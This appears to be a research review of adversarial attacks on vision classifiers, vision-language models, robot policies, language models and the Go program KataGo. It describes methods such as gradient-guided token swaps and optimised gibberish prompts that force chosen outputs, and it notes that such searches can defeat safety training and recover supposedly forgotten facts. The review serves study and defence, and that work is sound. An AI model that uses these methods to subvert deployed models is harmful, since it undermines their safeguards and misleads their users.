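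Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so its error rate on the chosen poses is almost no evidence that the failures transferred from Inception-v3. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so only 27.7% of the time. A more informative result is that YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different photograph collection, misclassified 75.5% of the poses.

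Retraining helped mainly with objects the network had seen. After Alcorn and colleagues added adversarial poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. With one 3D model per class, the added images gave the network little information about how other objects in the class look from unusual angles, such as other fire engines seen from below.

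### Gradients, evolution and learned distributions

Following the gradient is harder through a renderer than through a classifier, because standard graphics software includes steps that have no usable gradient. Alcorn and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was a differentiable renderer, which replaces those steps with smooth approximations. The other was to estimate each slope by nudging a setting up and down by a small amount and rendering both pictures:

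$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\approx\frac{L(w_i+h/2)-L(w_i-h/2)}{h}$$

They stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which turned the six settings into nine numbers to adjust. Each step took 18 renders, two for each number, so a run of 100 steps took 1,800. This method produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time, compared with 78% for a random search that concentrated on promising distances. The differentiable renderer succeeded only 32% of the time, though under slightly different test conditions. Its gradients were noisy, and it was several orders of magnitude slower. Exact gradients are much less valuable for adjusting six settings than for adjusting thousands of pixels, where they are decisive.

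Most later attacks use evolutionary search, often a method called CMA-ES. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the settings, draws a batch from it, scores the resulting pictures, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that scored best. Like the evolutionary search for fooling images, it needs no gradients, so it works with any renderer or simulator. Its weakness is that the distribution tends to settle on one kind of failure.

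A third approach makes the distribution itself the goal. ViewFool, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns a distribution of camera positions from which a network fails. It renders each object with a neural radiance field, a small network trained on pictures of the object from many sides that can then produce views from new ones. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, extended it to GMVFool. Both methods solve

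$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

where $v$ is a viewpoint and $p$ a distribution of viewpoints. The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out, so the second term discourages the search from collapsing onto a single point. A whole region of bad viewpoints matters more in practice than an isolated one, because a moving camera is unlikely to hit one exact position. An isolated failure may also come from a flaw in the reconstructed object.

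ViewFool uses one Gaussian for $p$, while GMVFool uses a mixture of several to cover separate regions of failure. The table gives the share of viewpoints that fooled two classifiers.

| Search | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints | 64.1% | 19.9% |
| ViewFool | 91.5% | 73.9% |
| GMVFool, five Gaussians | 91.6% | 70.2% |

GMVFool found more varied adversarial viewpoints than ViewFool but did not have a higher success rate. On ResNet-50, its entropy was −0.7, compared with −10.1 for ViewFool. Swin-B, the stronger classifier, was right four times in five when tested only on random viewpoints.

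GMVFool's initial search takes 5,000 renders per object (100 in each of 50 steps), more than the finite-difference run needs. The realism of the pictures depends more on their source than on the search. Purchased 3D models can look artificial, and radiance fields need pictures from many sides. Newer methods need only one photograph or a sentence, but a generative network has to fill in everything the input leaves out.

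### Training on adversarial viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues built GMVFool mainly to supply the inner attack for adversarial training. They made 1,000 synthetic objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and held back one object per class for testing. Because running the full search at every training step would have been far too slow, they updated the viewpoint distribution for only one object per class in each pass through the data and shared distributions among objects of the same class. Sharing works because viewpoints that make the model misclassify one sofa tend to make it misclassify other sofas too.

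The table gives accuracy on the held-back objects, seen from viewpoints that GMVFool found.

| Added to ordinary training photographs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Renders from common viewpoints | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Renders from random viewpoints | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Renders from viewpoints found by GMVFool | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Unlike the retrained AlexNet, these networks improved greatly on new objects, probably in large part because they were trained on nine objects per class instead of one, although the range of viewpoints was also narrower.

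The gains on real photographs were much smaller. On ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual positions, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. On frames from Objectron, a set of videos filmed around everyday objects, it rose by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the object. Nobody had searched these pictures for failures, so there was less to gain. The network may also have learned to recognise rendered objects in particular, which results on renders alone can't rule out.

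### Searching a generative network

A generative network can vary much more than pose. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently, with no requirement that it resemble an existing one. They trained a generator $g$ that turns a label $y$ and a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture, then searched over $z$:

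$$\min_z\; -\log p_T\big(g(z,y)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c\big(y\mid g(z,y)\big)\;+\;\lambda_1 D(z,z_0)$$

The first term raises the target network's probability for the wrong label $T$. The second uses a separate classifier $c$ to check that the picture still looks like a $y$. The third penalises moving far from the random starting point $z_0$, so different starting points give different pictures.

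The generated images have no original to take a label from, so five crowd workers labelled each one and could say that it belonged to no class. Song and colleagues attacked the provably trained digit classifier, which small changes can fool on at most 5.8% of digits. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of the generated images that fooled it. The certificate still holds, because it never covered newly generated digits. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the 88.8% is the share of valid digits among images that had already fooled the network.

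When workers saw a generated image next to a real digit, they picked out the generated one 78.2% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The failures were quite specific to the attacked network. Song and colleagues crafted images against a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, and kept only those that workers confirmed. A network with the same design but ordinary training still classified 95.1% of them correctly.

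The attack in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence such as "a dog sitting on the floor". A diffusion model turns random noise into a matching picture by removing the noise in many small steps, and the attack adjusts the unfinished picture along the way. Gradients computed on a half-finished picture are misleading, because the target network receives only the finished one. The attack therefore jumps ahead in a few coarse steps to a rough version of the final picture and computes the gradient on that.

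The scoring is stricter than usual in two ways. The wrong label has to fall outside the correct label's broader category, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark doesn't count as a failure. An attack also counts only if the classifier correctly labels a similar picture that the generator made without the attack. On this measure, images crafted against ResNet-50 succeeded 47.9% of the time on average across six classifiers, compared with 34.9% for the best earlier method. In a separate test with four-option questions about pictures, images crafted against a small CLIP network fooled a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 35.1% of the time.

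Hu and colleagues also generated whole 3D objects, keeping the coarse shape and searching over the finer details and surface. They varied the camera angle during the search so that the attack would work from many sides. The reported success rate against ResNet-50 was 92.2%, but this covers only the 21.5% of generated objects that the network recognised without the attack. The attack therefore caused a failure on about 198 of every 1,000 objects. When they re-rendered some of the objects in different software, with new lighting and materials, the network's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20.0%. They didn't test physical copies.

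### Pose and lighting attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models match pictures to text or answer questions about them. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, attacked these models by rotating, shifting or resizing the main object in a single photograph. Their system, AdvDreamer, cuts out the object, fills in the background behind it, and builds a rough 3D version. It then adjusts six settings (three angles, two shifts and a scale) and blends the object back into the scene.

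CMA-ES searches these settings for 15 rounds, which takes about 17 minutes per photograph on one graphics card. To discourage broken-looking pictures, AdvDreamer picks the ten most damaging candidates in each round, then keeps the five that look most natural. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network to judge naturalness, using 120,000 examples that GPT-4o had scored and volunteers had corrected.

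Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, leave the object in place and change the light. They describe the lighting as a sum of $N$ soft spots:

$$F(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-c_i\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

Here $u$ is a point in the picture, and each spot has a centre $c_i$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$. A spot with a radius of 50 pixels keeps 61% of its brightness 50 pixels from the centre and 14% at 100 pixels. Each centre has two coordinates, so three spots have 12 settings. A diffusion model redraws the photograph under the chosen light, and CMA-ES tests up to 4,000 redrawn versions.

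Each study used 300 photographs per dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attack | Model and task | Original photographs | Random settings | Searched settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming the object | 98.0 | 62.6 | 18.0 |
| Pose | BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, naming the object | 81.0 | 55.7 | 15.7 |
| Pose | GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.3 |
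| Lighting | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming the object | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Lighting | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, naming the object | 98 | 93 | 84 |
| Lighting | LLaVA-1.6, answering questions | 64 | 50 | 43 |

Random settings account for 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o lost and about half of what OpenCLIP lost under new lighting. The researchers also attacked the question-answering models indirectly, by crafting the pictures against an image encoder such as CLIP and then giving them to those models. A search that used GPT-4o's own answers might have caused a larger drop. All these models are now several generations old, so the figures don't describe current ones.

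OpenCLIP's 18.0% accuracy comes from one picture per photograph, taken at the centre of the distribution that AdvDreamer learned. Accuracy averaged 54.0% over ten random draws from the same distribution, not far below the 62.6% for random poses. The worst failures therefore seem to depend on a fairly precise combination of settings, which a real camera would rarely reproduce by accident.

### Is the pose to blame, or the generator?

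A generative network can produce smeared textures, distorted shapes or physically impossible shadows. If the target network then fails, these artefacts may be the cause, rather than the pose or lighting. Searching makes the problem worse because it keeps whatever raises the failure score, whether that is a difficult pose or an artefact.

AdvDreamer's results suggest that this happens. When Ruan and colleagues switched off the naturalness check, OpenCLIP's accuracy on draws from the learned distribution fell from 54.0% to 48.6%, so some of the extra failures came from unnatural pictures. GPT-4o's average realism rating was 1.60 without the check and still only 2.52 with it, on what appears to be a five-point scale. The lighting attack has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate naturalness on a four-point scale, and the average for the pictures used to test OpenCLIP fell from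 3.65 for the originals to 2.56 under random lighting and 2.11 after the search. They didn't recreate the lighting with real lamps.

A simple control is to send each photograph through the whole process without changing the pose or the light. If accuracy still falls, the process is at fault. Alcorn and colleagues tested their renderer this way by checking ordinary views. Hu and colleagues' 3D objects fail the same kind of check, since ResNet-50 misclassified nearly four-fifths of them before any attack, although some of those errors may come from awkward angles as the objects rotated. For pictures, they count only cases where the unattacked version is classified correctly. This excludes objects that the generator drew badly from the start, but not flaws that appear during the attack.

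The most convincing test uses real objects. Ruan and colleagues ran AdvDreamer on photographs of 12 everyday objects, then put the real objects in the poses AdvDreamer found and filmed them. OpenCLIP identified every object correctly in its natural pose and none in the generated pictures, and it was right in 51.3% of the video frames. When LLaVA-1.5 chose from a list of answers, its accuracy fell from 83.3% on the natural poses to 25.0% on the generated pictures and 33.6% on the video.

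The poses are therefore a real problem, but for OpenCLIP about half of the apparent damage disappeared when the generator was no longer used. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the data and to camera movement. That is possible, but artefacts would produce the same gap. Without footage of the same objects in random poses, we also can't tell from the 51.3% how much the search contributed.

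### Robots that fail on a reshaped object

For a robot, failure is easier to define, because a simulator can check whether the robot did the job, but the tester has to make sure the job is still possible. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that make a robot's control network, or policy, fail. A vision-language model or a person chooses which points on a digital object can move and which stay fixed. An evolutionary search then moves the movable points, and software bends the surface smoothly between the chosen points. The search runs the policy on each new shape in a simulator and keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates.

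Goel and colleagues attacked a grasping network on 22 household objects, two policies that insert a plug into a socket, and one that opens drawers. The average grasping success rate fell by 76.3% of its original value. Depending on who chose the points, success fell by 67% to 78% for the plugs and by 62% to 99% for the drawers. When they limited how far the points could move, success still fell by 43% to 61%. As with the vision-language models, much of the drop did not depend on the search, since bending the same points at random cut grasping success by 65.1%, only 11 points less than the full search.

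They then 3D-printed some of the shapes. A real arm inserted the original plug in 90% of attempts, but two reshaped plugs in only 22.5% and 55%, over 40 attempts each. The success rates in simulation for the reshaped plugs were 25% and 45%. A second arm's grasping success rate fell from 80% to 30% with a reshaped mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a reshaped screwdriver, over 20 attempts each. Simulated and real results agreed much more closely than AdvDreamer's did, perhaps because the search changed the shape directly, without an image generator.

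To address the possibility that the new plugs were simply harder to insert, Goel and colleagues retrained the policy in simulation on each one. The real arm then did about as well as before with the original plug and succeeded 90% and 82.5% of the time with the new ones, so the task had been possible. But they tested each retrained policy on the shape it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that it would handle shapes found by a new search.

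### Searching for many different failing scenes

A search that only maximises failure may keep finding the same weakness. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead collects many different failures using quality diversity, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites. It attacks vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The search varies 25 settings of a simulated table-top scene: the positions of the objects, the camera's position and angle, the lamp's position, and the colours of the background and reflections.

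If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the search might move the bowl to the far side of the table, so that the instruction no longer matches the scene. An extra step repairs each scene with the smallest change that makes the instruction match again. The policy then attempts the task four times in each scene. If it fails all four, the scene scores zero, because the task might be impossible and there is no successful attempt to learn from. The search therefore favors scenes where the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails over scenes where it fails every time.

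To measure variety, Zhao and colleagues record the policy's internal activations at the start of each attempt, reduce them to two numbers, and use those to place the scene in a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Each cell has a threshold $t$ that starts at zero. A scene with failure rate $\hat P$ earns the search a reward of $\hat P-t$, and the threshold then rises:

$$t\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha\max(\hat P,\,t), \qquad \alpha=0.1$$

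Suppose the first scene placed in a cell makes the policy fail three of its four attempts. The reward is 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.075. A second scene in that cell with the same failure rate gets a reward of 0.675, and a third gets about 0.61. The reward shrinks each time a known failure is repeated, which pushes CMA-ES towards new ones.

The three policies succeeded in over 96% of attempts on the standard scenes, yet the search found hundreds of failing scenes for each. CMA-ES without the reward for variety found about as many failing scenes for two of the policies, but those scenes were more alike. For π0.5, the most robust policy, the search with that reward also found more failures. Zhao and colleagues then retrained each policy on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes and tested it on held-out scenes.

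| Policy | Standard scenes, before | Standard scenes, after | Searched scenes, before | Searched scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 89.6% | 54.8% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 93.8% | 47.2% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 95.6% | 38.0% | 81.8% |

The success rates before retraining partly reflect how the scenes were chosen, because the search kept only scenes where the policy failed some attempts and passed others. Retraining helped π0.5 a great deal but hardly helped π0-FAST, which also scored seven points lower on the standard scenes afterward. The test scenes also came from searches against the original policies, not the retrained ones.

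Failing scenes were common, which π0-FAST's near-perfect scores on the standard scenes had not revealed. When Zhao and colleagues drew the settings evenly from their full ranges, the model failed so consistently that no scene qualified as difficult but possible.

They also ran policies on a real arm, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks. The policy retrained on the varied scenes moved to the correct bowl more reliably than the others, which often went to the same wrong spot. This is evidence that the retraining carries over to the real world. They didn't rebuild the failing scenes on a real table, so they didn't test whether the failures carry over too.

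### Failures inside the training distribution

Missing data may explain only some of these failures. Photographers rarely take pictures of buses from underneath, so a network has little chance to learn that view. Ruan and colleagues explain the transfer of AdvDreamer's pictures between models in this way. Alcorn and colleagues were more cautious and suggested that ImageNet may lack uncommon poses, or that networks may be fragile even close to the poses they know.

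Madan and colleagues searched for failures inside the training distribution and found them, which challenges the first explanation (*In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*). Such a test requires knowing the training distribution exactly. With a renderer, the researcher can draw the camera and lamp positions for the training pictures from fixed ranges and then search only within those ranges. This is impossible with photographs collected from the internet, because their distribution is unknown.

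The result is unsurprising, because a network with a low average error can still fail on individual inputs. After retraining, AlexNet still mislabelled 6.7% of random poses of the 30 objects it had trained on.

More data still helps, as the viewpoint training showed. But failure on a pose doesn't by itself show that the training set lacked that pose, and calling an input OOD because the network fails on it is circular. A tester who suspects missing data has to compare the failing image with the training set directly. The distinction also affects the choice of defence, because an OOD detector isn't designed to reject scenes that the training data covered.

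## Attacks on language models and game-playing programs

Pixel values, camera angles and lamp positions can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can improve an input gradually. Text doesn't allow this, because the smallest edit swaps one token for another. In a board game, the attacker can only reach a position through legal moves, against an opponent who is also moving.

### Swapping tokens instead of following the gradient

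A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, as it does for the pixels in an image. But a step along the gradient almost always ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any token, and the attacker can submit only tokens. Rounding to the nearest token doesn't help much, because after a small step the nearest token is normally the one the attacker started with.

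The gradient can still suggest which swap to try. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the current token and a possible replacement, then

$$L_{\text{new}}\approx L_{\text{old}}+\nabla_e L\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient were (0.5, −2). A swap that moves the embedding by (0.2, 0.3) should change the loss by 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. One gradient calculation is therefore enough to rank every possible replacement. The ranking is rough because, as Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlitchMiner*, the formula is accurate only for nearby points and most tokens are far apart. So attackers run the model on the most promising swaps, keep the one that gives the lowest loss, and repeat.

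### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used this kind of search to find 20-token prompts that make a chatbot output a particular sentence. Their 600 benign targets were news headlines and the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles and corporate emails. A prompt succeeded only if the reply contained the target word for word. One successful prompt was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, to which the chatbot Vicuna-7B replied that Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer.

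| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Email sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The search worked much better on short targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B, but for targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10%. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate for LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

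Cherepanova and Zou's search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random string of tokens, although they write that such prompts can produce any target text. The search seems to work mainly for text that is already fairly likely under the model. They also attacked a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search recovered facts from the books in 36% of cases, compared with 66% for the original model. Such searches can also defeat safety training, which Cherepanova and Zou take as a sign that this training doesn't extend to OOD prompts.

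Successful gibberish was sometimes more effective than a plain request. LLaMA2-7B gave the tokens of the Wikipedia targets a typical probability of about 55% after gibberish, compared with 15% after "Repeat this sentence:" and the sentence itself, possibly because chatbots often begin their replies with a polite preamble instead of the target. The request worked better on Vicuna-7B, with a probability of about 91%, compared with 77% after gibberish.

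Some tokens in the prompts are related to the target text. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, although prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets. The models had probably trained on Wikipedia, so the word may lead them to write in Wikipedia's style.

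Cherepanova and Zou also recorded LLaMA2-7B's internal activations at the last token of each prompt and projected them into two dimensions. Successful gibberish, natural requests and random tokens formed three separate clusters. The model therefore processes optimised gibberish differently from both English and random tokens, even though it assigns the gibberish about as low a probability as random tokens.

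These prompts break easily. Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of them from working, and changing two or more stopped over 90%. Deleting the punctuation stopped 97%. One token is a twentieth of the prompt, so these are larger changes than a small step in brightness. A service could still block most of these prompts by slightly altering every input. But the search produced them without that defence, so the 97% doesn't show how well it would work against an adaptive attack.

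### Irrelevant instructions that change test scores

Gibberish is easy to spot, but Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable instructions that seem unrelated to the task yet change how well a model does it. They had a language model write 24 candidates about tone, persona or ritual, and rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "number" and "calculate" for mathematics. They tried the candidates on training questions, had the prompt-writing model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The search uses only the target model's answers, so it works as a black-box attack.

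The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard is an automatic method that writes prompts tailored to each task.

| Model | Asked to reason step by step | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Every candidate prompt still told the model to answer the question directly, and that instruction could explain most of the effect. Batorski and colleagues tested prompts made almost entirely of gibberish, with just enough English to set the format of the answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these prompts, 54.4% with readable irrelevant prompts, and 41.1% with the best standard prompt.

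The transfer results also suggest that answer format matters. With prompts found for it on medical questions, OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.7% with prompts found on GSM8K itself. With the same medical prompts, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.13% on GSM8K. A score that close to zero seems to reflect answers in the wrong form, such as a letter where the test expects a number, more than bad arithmetic.

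An attacker could search for prompts that make a model fail. On OpenBookQA, an elementary science test on which Qwen3.5-27B normally scores above 90%, prompts found this way made it choose wrong answers 81.0% of the time. Others made it pick the first option 99.9% of the time. The model that wrote these prompts was told to evoke misdirection in the first case and primacy in the second, so the prompts were not entirely irrelevant to the task. Their meaning contributed to the effect, since on GPQA readable prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose the first option 99.7% of the time, while gibberish did so only 56.7% of the time.

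On GPQA, the prompts found by search made Qwen3.5-27B answer wrong 72.2% of the time, but random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time. The prompts may only have stopped the model from solving the questions, without steering it towards wrong answers.

### Glitch tokens

A single vocabulary entry can make a language model fail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they deleted one space, so that the question contained "TheNitrome", the model wrote about curry dishes. "TheNitrome" is a glitch token, an entry in the model's vocabulary that received very little training.

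Glitch tokens arise because developers build the vocabulary separately from the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. They usually run it on a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model. If a username is common in the first collection and almost absent from the second, it gets its own token but the model barely learns how to use it. Merging also leaves fragments such as "TheNitrome", a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan". Because the full username has its own token, the fragment's token appears only in the rare text where "Fan" doesn't follow.

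A model's weights can also reveal untrained tokens. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each update. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore shrinks towards zero. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this to rank tokens by the length of their embeddings. For models that share embeddings between input and output, they instead measured how closely the direction of each embedding matched that of tokens known to be unused.

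They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. On the open model OLMo v1.7, this confirmed 175 tokens. Testing the whole vocabulary of nearly 50,000 tokens confirmed 191, so testing only the most suspicious 2% found about 92% of them.

Models that share a tokenizer provide good evidence for this explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B trained the model and its tokenizer on the same data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has many times more under-trained tokens.

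GlitchMiner, by Wu and colleagues, looks for glitch tokens by using the approximation for token swaps to find tokens that leave the model most uncertain when it has to repeat them. It doesn't rely on the length or direction of the embeddings. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens GlitchMiner checked were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found.

### How common are they?

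Land and Bartolo put severely under-trained tokens at 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that glitch tokens make up 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary across ten models. Much of this difference comes from the definitions. *GlitchPatch* counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that test, Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. They also tested only the top 2% of candidates, so they couldn't have found more than 2%.

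The broad definition includes many tokens that training did cover. A model receives a token as one unit, without its letters, so it can use a word correctly and still miscount its characters. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found failed only the counting task. Using the same three tasks, Li and colleagues found 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models. These include the common German word "wurden", which one model repeated as "werden", and an insult that GPT-4 declined to repeat. Such tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three datasets used to train chatbots, which suggests that not all of them are rare.

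The narrower problem did affect major commercial models, however. Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the under-trained tokens in its vocabulary. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Repairing glitch tokens by respelling them

GlitchPatch changes the tokens a model receives and leaves the model itself unchanged. For each known glitch token, it searches for another sequence of tokens that spells the same text, tests the best candidates on the model, and stores one that works. When the glitch token appears in an input, GlitchPatch substitutes the stored sequence. In one example, a model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts. After the substitution, it described the library.

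On average, this repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens across the ten models and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. The best earlier method repaired 70.7% and had to change the model. Average accuracy over five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8% in a test of factual questions, copying and code completion with glitch tokens in the input.

A simpler repair is to delete the merge that creates the glitch token, but this can also break normal tokens that depend on that merge. For example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". On Llama 3.1 8B, deletion repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, raising the overall share of glitch tokens from 17.2% to 18.9%. GlitchPatch avoids this because it substitutes only the glitch tokens.

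The repair protects against accidents much better than against attacks. Qwen3.8-27B still has 3,681 glitch tokens after the repair, and an attacker needs only one. About 5% of that model's glitch tokens can't be repaired because no sequence of normal tokens spells the same text. Developers also have to rebuild the substitution table whenever they fine-tune the model, which takes up to about two hours on eight graphics cards.

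### Unusual spellings that models handle well

GlitchPatch relies on models' ability to handle sequences of tokens that their tokenizer would never produce. The word "cat" is normally one token, but a model's vocabulary also allows "c" followed by "at". Tokenizers are deterministic, so a model trained on "cat" as one token almost never encounters the split version. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split the text of 20 benchmarks this way and measured how much of the normal score each of three models kept.

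| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages somewhat overstate how well the weaker models did, because over half the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model that understood nothing would still keep part of its score by guessing. On one set of science questions, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 39.6%. But some unusual splits improved accuracy. Llama normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, its accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

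This tolerance comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses. Base models, which haven't had this training, replied to text split into single characters with sentences such as "I aam glade tio hear". The replies were sometimes on topic, so the models had extracted at least some of the meaning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the split text looks misspelled and that a base model continues in the same style. Instruction tuning separates the request from the response, so the model no longer copies the request's apparent mistakes.

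Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not make a model fail. The split texts are at least as foreign to the training data as a sentence containing one glitch token, but their short pieces appear often in that data as parts of other words. A glitch token's embedding, by contrast, has barely been trained. However, the splits were random, and nobody had searched for the most damaging ones.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

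In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses this output to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. KataGo learned by self-play, so its training distribution is essentially the positions that arise when two copies of it play each other.

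Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat it:

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo, so that it no longer learns.
2. Have a new, randomly initialised network play against the frozen copy. When the new network searches ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network.
3. Train the new network only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo without learning to imitate it.
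4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker wins often enough, switch to a stronger version or give KataGo more search.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or compute gradients through it, so the attack was between white-box and black-box.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the corrected program, it produced a different strategy, the cyclic attack.

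The cyclic attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. Every position is legal, and KataGo makes half the moves that lead to it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. Self-play gives neither side much reason to create such a ring, so the training games probably contained few of them.

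When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well beyond the level of the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Despite its wins against KataGo, the attacker loses to human amateurs.

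### Transfer to other programs, and to people

The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, and the other programs often chose different moves.

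People transferred the attack to other programs much more successfully than the trained attacker did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The weakness is therefore more widespread than the trained attacker's low success rates suggest, because a person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new opponent.

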